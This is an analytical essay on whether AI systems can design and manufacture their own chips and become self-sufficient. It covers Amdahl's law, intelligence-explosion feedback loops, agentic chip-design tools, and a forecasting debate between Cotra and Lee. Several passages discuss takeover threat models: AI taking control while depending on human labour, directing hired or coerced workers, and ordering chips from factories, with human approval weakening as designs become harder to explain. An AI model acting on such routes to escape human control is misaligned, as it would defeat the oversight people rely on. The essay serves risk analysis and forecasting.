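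The number of RepRaps and related 3D printers grew from four at the start of 2008 to an estimated 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling about every three months. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many were made using other RepRaps. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) argues that hardly any owners print more printers, because a mass-produced one costs less. A machine that can copy itself may therefore spread mainly through ordinary factories.

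### How much faster design can help

AI has so far sped up the design of computers more than their manufacture. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, shows how much difference this can make. If a share *p* of a project becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

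Take an illustrative chip project of 24 months, with 15 months of design followed by 9 months of manufacturing and testing.

| Speed-up of design | Design (months) | Everything else (months) | Total (months) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 9 | 24 | 1 |
| 2 times | 7.5 | 9 | 16.5 | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 0.15 | 9 | 9.15 | 2.6 times |
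| Instant | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2.7 times |

Once design is ten times as fast, making it instant would save only another month and a half. Cutting a third from the other nine months would save three months. The nine-month figure is hypothetical, but a long wait is realistic, since OpenAI's first Jalapeño chips took about six months to come back after tape-out.

The calculation assumes that better design tools leave the rest of the project unchanged, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose manufacturing a second version to correct a design error took four of the nine months. If AI found the error before the first version was manufactured, the project would take 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 months, which is 3.7 times as fast as the original. A company might instead use the time saved to design a better chip.

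### Three feedback loops

Amdahl's law covers a single project, but faster computers can also help to design their successors. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops this could create, which have very different delays.

| Loop | How it works | Main delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI researchers | Experiments and training runs, from days to months | The existing chips are enough for the research |
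| Chip technology | AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI | Design and manufacture, often more than a year | Large improvements in chips remain possible |
| Chip production | AI and robots build more chip factories | Construction and equipment, several years | Machines can do or direct most of the physical work |

An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Forethought argued that this could happen through software alone, through software and chip technology together, or through all three loops. If the software loop stalled, the slower loops could still accelerate progress.

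Whether a loop accelerates depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make. Suppose that each time the total research done so far doubles, AI researchers become 2^*r* times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the researchers work 2^*r* times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long. The table uses illustrative numbers, starting with a doubling that takes 12 months.

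| Case | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| *r* = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *r* = 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| *r* = 2, plus a 9-month wait each time | 21 | 15 | 12 | 10.5 |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the last row, each doubling takes at least nine months because it must wait that long for new chips.

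Supporters of the theory can reply that research can continue during the wait. With enough AI researchers, the next generation of chips might be eight times as good as the last instead of twice as good. Progress would then come in larger jumps, but it could still accelerate. This reply is convincing only if researchers can plan such a jump without testing the steps in between, but chip engineers often learn what is wrong with a process by making wafers.

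### Objections to each loop

The main objection to the software loop is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. If half of the research time went on experiments that nobody could speed up, Amdahl's law would limit the overall gain to a factor of two. The limit is not fixed, because better researchers could choose more informative experiments or test their ideas on smaller models. How much the smaller models would help depends on how well their results predict those from large ones.

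For chip technology, the published gains from AI are still much too small. The best improvement OpenAI reported in AMD's circuits was 14%, and doubling performance would take more than five successive gains of that size. A new architecture or manufacturing process could bring a much larger improvement. But a new process requires physical trials and new equipment, so this loop would then face some of the same delays as chip production.

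No set of machines comes close to complete closure, but on Earth they do not need it. Industry as a whole already makes all of its own equipment, with people doing whatever machines cannot. The chip-production loop therefore resembles NASA's lunar factory, with human labor in place of imports, and its growth depends on how quickly that labor can expand. If machines did 96% of the work in building and running chip factories, the same workforce could support 25 times as much production. Beyond that, growth would require more workers or further automation.

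Freitas and Zachary describe an early plan for a factory where robots would help to make other robots, which the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced in 1980. The company expected to produce $70 million worth of goods in the first year with 100 staff, and $300 million worth five years later with 200. Output per worker would have roughly doubled, which is far short of explosive growth. A company running this type of factory also needs buyers, so it has no reason to keep multiplying its robots just because it can.

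All three loops depend on AI that can do nearly all of the relevant work. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a later version of the argument, explicitly assumes that AI will become this capable and does not assess whether or when it will. Partial automation would still speed up research, but the tasks left to people would limit the gain, just as the nine months of manufacturing limit the gain from faster chip design.

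## The argument that hardware automation remains narrow

People who doubt that computers will soon build other computers usually accept that programs can place macros, write Verilog and run much of a factory. But they call these abilities narrow, for three reasons:

1. People set the goal that each system works towards.
2. The systems succeed only where a tool can check the result automatically.
3. People do the physical work.

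They conclude that these systems, even taken together, are not machines that sustain or reproduce themselves.

The reason about physical work is enough to support this conclusion for now. A computer that cannot replace its own power supply does not sustain itself, however well it designs chips. The reason about goals is unnecessary, since von Neumann's machine reproduces itself even though someone else wrote its tape. Goals matter to whether a system acts on its own initiative, which is a separate question. The reason about checking matters mainly for predictions, because it suggests that progress will slow on tasks without good tests.

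### Who holds it, and who rejects it

Chip researchers tend to emphasise setting goals and checking results. For *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Tom's Hardware interviewed Igor Markov, a critic of AlphaChip, and Sagar Karandikar, a Berkeley researcher who worked on ArchAgent. Karandikar said "there is still a lot of human guidance". In his project, people came up with ideas and steered the language model, which worked out the details of each cache policy. Markov's main doubt is whether a method that works in five cases works in general.

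Bill Dally of Nvidia similarly thinks AI is still "a long way" from designing chips without human input, even though his company's tools can now move a cell library to a new process overnight on one graphics processor (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*).

In debates about AI risk, the argument is usually about physical work. An AI system that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply unless robots could keep the power stations running. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* accepts this and names chip factories as the main difficulty. But it describes robots building more robots as a stage in a possible takeover, whereas others find the need for robots reassuring.

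By contrast, some companies want to take people out of chip design. Li (2026), who works at the start-up Nova Silicon, argues in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* that only an autonomous system would change the industry. Li expects such a system to be tens to hundreds of times faster than one with people in the loop. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speedup would leave people at most 1% of the original work. The expected speedup gives companies a motive to remove people, but Li reports no experiment showing that they can.

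Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's creators Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, has raised $335 million for a similar aim. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) says the goal is "ultimately to use AI to design its own silicon substrate". Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the company optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into blocks. Goldie said that designing a chip in a week would make possible such things as custom chips for spacecraft or augmented reality, but she did not claim that Ricursive had designed one that fast. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* reports that in January 2026 the company had no chip on the market and no public benchmarks.

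### Do people still set the goals?

People still set the goals, but those goals leave more and more decisions open. For Frostbite, people chose the programs and the scoring criteria, and agents chose the instruction set and the architecture. Dally describes a much looser brief in Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, where he says he would love to say "Design me a new GPU", go skiing for a couple of days, and come back to a finished chip. A person would still have set that goal, yet hardly anyone would call the system narrow. Employers also set goals for human engineers, and they can do so because they are in charge, whatever the engineers are able to do.

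Markov offers a better defence of the claim about goals. He says that if someone asks a model for the best chip for AI without defining "best", it could produce anything, and the engineers will have to correct one unwanted result after another. Verkor's agent had this problem on a small scale when its brief set no limit on clock cycles per instruction. An experienced engineer would have known that the customer cared about speed or would have asked about it.

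Models can supply some of the missing detail. Markov gives the example of the network of wires that carries power across a chip. Engineers sometimes describe its geometry in ordinary English, which someone must then turn into a formal description. AI has cut this step from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though people still check the output. But the engineer already knows what the network should look like, whereas deciding what a new chip is for means weighing customers, costs and rival products. A mistake in that decision may not become clear until the chip fails to sell.

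### Can narrow steps add up to a broad ability?

The second reason, that systems succeed only where tools can check the results, is less of a limit than it seems, because tools can check a large part of chip design. 凤凰网's *AI会取代芯片工程师？* (2026), a Chinese version of an article from the chip-industry site SemiWiki, lists debugging, verification, placement, tuning and even the search for architectures as problems that have many possible answers and whose results a machine can test. If agents could do all of these tasks and pass the results along, they might design a chip together even though each agent did only one task.

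Eric Drexler made a general case of this kind in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, some narrow and some broad, which together could do almost anything people wanted. One service could develop new ones. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, he did not expect this to produce a self-improving agent, because each service would solve only certain problems and human researchers would still apply the results. In this view, automating every part of AI research might be possible in theory, but it would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. In chip design, by contrast, Ricursive and Nova Silicon want to join all the steps.

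Joining steps is harder than doing them separately. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 agent systems and concluded that an agent's success at its own stage does not show that the next stage can use the result. For example, an agent may produce a smaller netlist that works, but pass it on with an outdated file of timing targets. The layout tool would then optimise the chip for the wrong speed.

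The checks between stages therefore matter as much as the agents. If a design passes through ten stages and an agent gets each one wrong 10% of the time, the finished design is right only about 35% of the time without checks. If a check after each stage catches nine out of ten faulty results, makes the agent redo them, and never rejects a good result, the share of accepted results that are faulty falls to about 1.1%, and the finished design is right about 90% of the time.

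The remaining faults are those the checks cannot detect, and they may be common in practice. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026), in *LLMs in Digital EDA*, cite a test in which 44.2% of the AI-written designs that had passed their testbenches failed a formal comparison with a correct version. They recommend an "orchestrator", a system that chooses which tools and agents to run next and keeps track of how earlier decisions affected later stages. They estimate that such systems stay fairly reliable on large designs, where simpler agents are right less than 20% of the time. But the estimate combines results from different models and benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that the orchestrator explains the difference. Design Conductor, which took a processor from a brief to a layout, is a more direct example of a system that links the stages of design.

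Rare bugs are another difficulty because, as Li points out, faults often come from an unusual combination of ordinary conditions. Suppose four conditions each occur independently in 5% of designs. A collection of 10,000 past designs would contain about 500 examples of each condition, but all four would occur together in only one design in 160,000, so the collection would probably have no example of that. Li uses this point against older machine-learning tools and argues that language models can instead reason from the physics. That may help, but a model that reasons well about each condition could still overlook how the four interact.

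A bug that reaches the factory can cost millions of dollars and delay a product for months, according to Youngman and colleagues. The expense and delay also limit how much an agent can learn from its failures. A coding agent can test thousands of attempts in a day, but if each manufactured version of a chip took six months, as Jalapeño's first chips did, ten attempts would take five years. The claim about checking is too strong for simulated designs, where agents have already linked many steps together, but checking is still a serious obstacle wherever the only adequate test is a real chip.

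### The dispute over the word "narrow"

People tend to stop regarding a part of chip design as a sign of intelligence once a program can do it. Markov recalls that finding the shortest route for a wire once seemed a human skill, and that undergraduates now learn the algorithm. Logic synthesis also seemed too abstract to automate. "EDA has always been a type of AI", he says, "because it automated what people did". If "narrow" only means "something a program can already do", hardware automation will always be narrow, and we can't use the label to predict what programs will be able to do.

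A fixed definition of "narrow", based on who sets the goal and whether a test can score the result, avoids this problem. But a task that is narrow by this definition can still be enormous. Designing a complete graphics processor to beat its predecessor on a standard set of programs would count as narrow, although it might occupy a thousand engineers for years.

A system that performs a narrow task is not necessarily narrow itself. AlphaChip can only place components, whereas GPT-6 Astra can write a testbench, copy a hidden circuit and answer questions about history. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that critics of Ricursive say self-improving AI works only for narrow tasks. In November 2026 Ricursive released Ripple-65B, which DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* describes as a general-purpose version of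 the model in the company's chip-design platform. By Ricursive's figures, Ripple-65B scored 80.52 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents. The score suggests that the model is not narrow, but it is not evidence that Ripple-65B designs good chips.

Companies also use the word "autonomous" too loosely. In June 2026 Cadence said its agent had reached Level 5, the top of its own scale. One of its directors described the demonstration as "bounded Level 5 in one domain" in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, and put most of the technology at Level 4. Synopsys also claims Level 5 abilities for its newest agents, but it says engineers "will and must always be in the loop" and leaves the main approvals to them. Readers can't tell from these labels how many hours of human work a project still needs or which decisions people make, which would be much more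 useful to know.

### Buying the physical work

An AI system can obtain a chip if it can send a factory a design file and a payment. Nvidia has no chip factory of its own and pays TSMC to make chips from its designs, yet it is still generally considered able to produce graphics processors. Relying on people to do the manufacturing therefore seems a poor reason to call a computer incapable of producing chips.

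Samuel Butler anticipated this objection in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). A scholar in the novel warns his country about the evolution of machines and considers the reply that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. He answers that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet everyone accepts that clover has a reproductive system. He counts the bees as part of that system and suggests that people might likewise be part of the machines' system. RepRap's designers used the same comparison for their printer.

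Butler's comparison of machines to plants that need bees supports the claim that machines can reproduce with human help, but it doesn't show that they are independent, since such a plant will die out without bees. People can also deliberately refuse to help, which bees cannot. Staff at a chip factory can ask who the customer is and what the chip is for, and turn down the order.

Small orders of chips are cheap. In 2023 the company Efabless charged from $9,750 per project, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully fabricated*. Hammond Pearce of New York University used Efabless to get a simple 8-bit circuit manufactured, with code that GPT-4 wrote in conversation with researchers. But the circuit was one block in a larger chip, and people handled the order.

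ETN's *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?*, a Finnish report on Architect Labs, puts the investment needed for an advanced chip at tens or hundreds of millions of euros. It adds that designers still depend on software from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys and on the factory's own design kit. A person or company normally has to sign contracts for all of these, so an AI system with money but no legal standing would need somebody to act for it.

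These barriers are much lower for an AI system that already works inside a chip company. The company has the licences, contracts and money, and its engineers routinely send finished designs to the factory. If agents wrote most of a design, the engineers' approval would be a real barrier only when they understood the design. Youngman and colleagues used their own judgement to rate 46 published systems, and found that autonomy was rising faster than explainability, meaning how easily a person can trace the reasons for a decision. 凤凰网 raises a related concern, that young engineers may never learn to recognise faults if agents do the routine work that used to train them.

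People can also be hired to do almost every other physical task. A system that could hire technicians would not need a robot able to free a transceiver from tangled cables, a task at which current robots fail because the setting has not been prepared for them. A computer could therefore direct the production of other computers, though it would still depend on people for the physical work. Computers that could carry on without people would pose different risks from computers that could only direct them.

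### What remains possible

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a test that separates these abilities. Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, imagines that every human suddenly dies. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could then keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, make wafers and build new chips. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra agrees with the sceptics that today's systems clearly lack the abilities for this. She adds that AI systems might take control of the world while people still did essential physical jobs, so people should not wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

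Cotra disagrees with the sceptics about the future. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debate when AI might pass her test. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's forecast rests largely on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and expected to see them everywhere soon. They worked, but they are still uncommon, perhaps because repairs and human support took up too much of the profit. He expects humanoid robots to have the same problem, since a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week is useless to most businesses. He also doubts that current robot hands come close to human ones.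 Cotra thinks humanoids are not yet useful mainly because of weak AI rather than weak hardware. If so, better models could make existing robots much more capable.

They also differ on how many robots the job would take. Cotra speaks of millions, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoids this year and doubled their output every year, they would make about ten million in ten years. Reaching 100 million would take a little over 13 years, and a billion nearly 17. Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore possible on her numbers but not on Lee's, unless production grew faster or AI found a way to do the job with fewer robots. Cotra takes the possibility of needing fewer robots seriously and mentions tiny machines based on biology.

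Chip factories also depend on tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her point about profit is plausible for common tasks, but trial and error would be slow because many of the trials would require making new wafers.

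Lee and Cotra do agree on an intermediate stage, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out an AI system's instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he doubts that people would put up with it. He believes such a society would need tens of millions of workers, because somebody has to be at every distant mine and in every crawl space with a broken cable. Cotra thinks it plausible that thousands would be enough. If she is right, a small group of willing or coerced people could keep the AI systems running.

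Cotra wants researchers to estimate how many people AI systems depend on and to track the number over time. She guesses that it is tens of millions today. The number could stay high even while automation advances quickly. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95–99% of the work in many jobs, with people doing the rest. Growing production could then use up all the labour saved.
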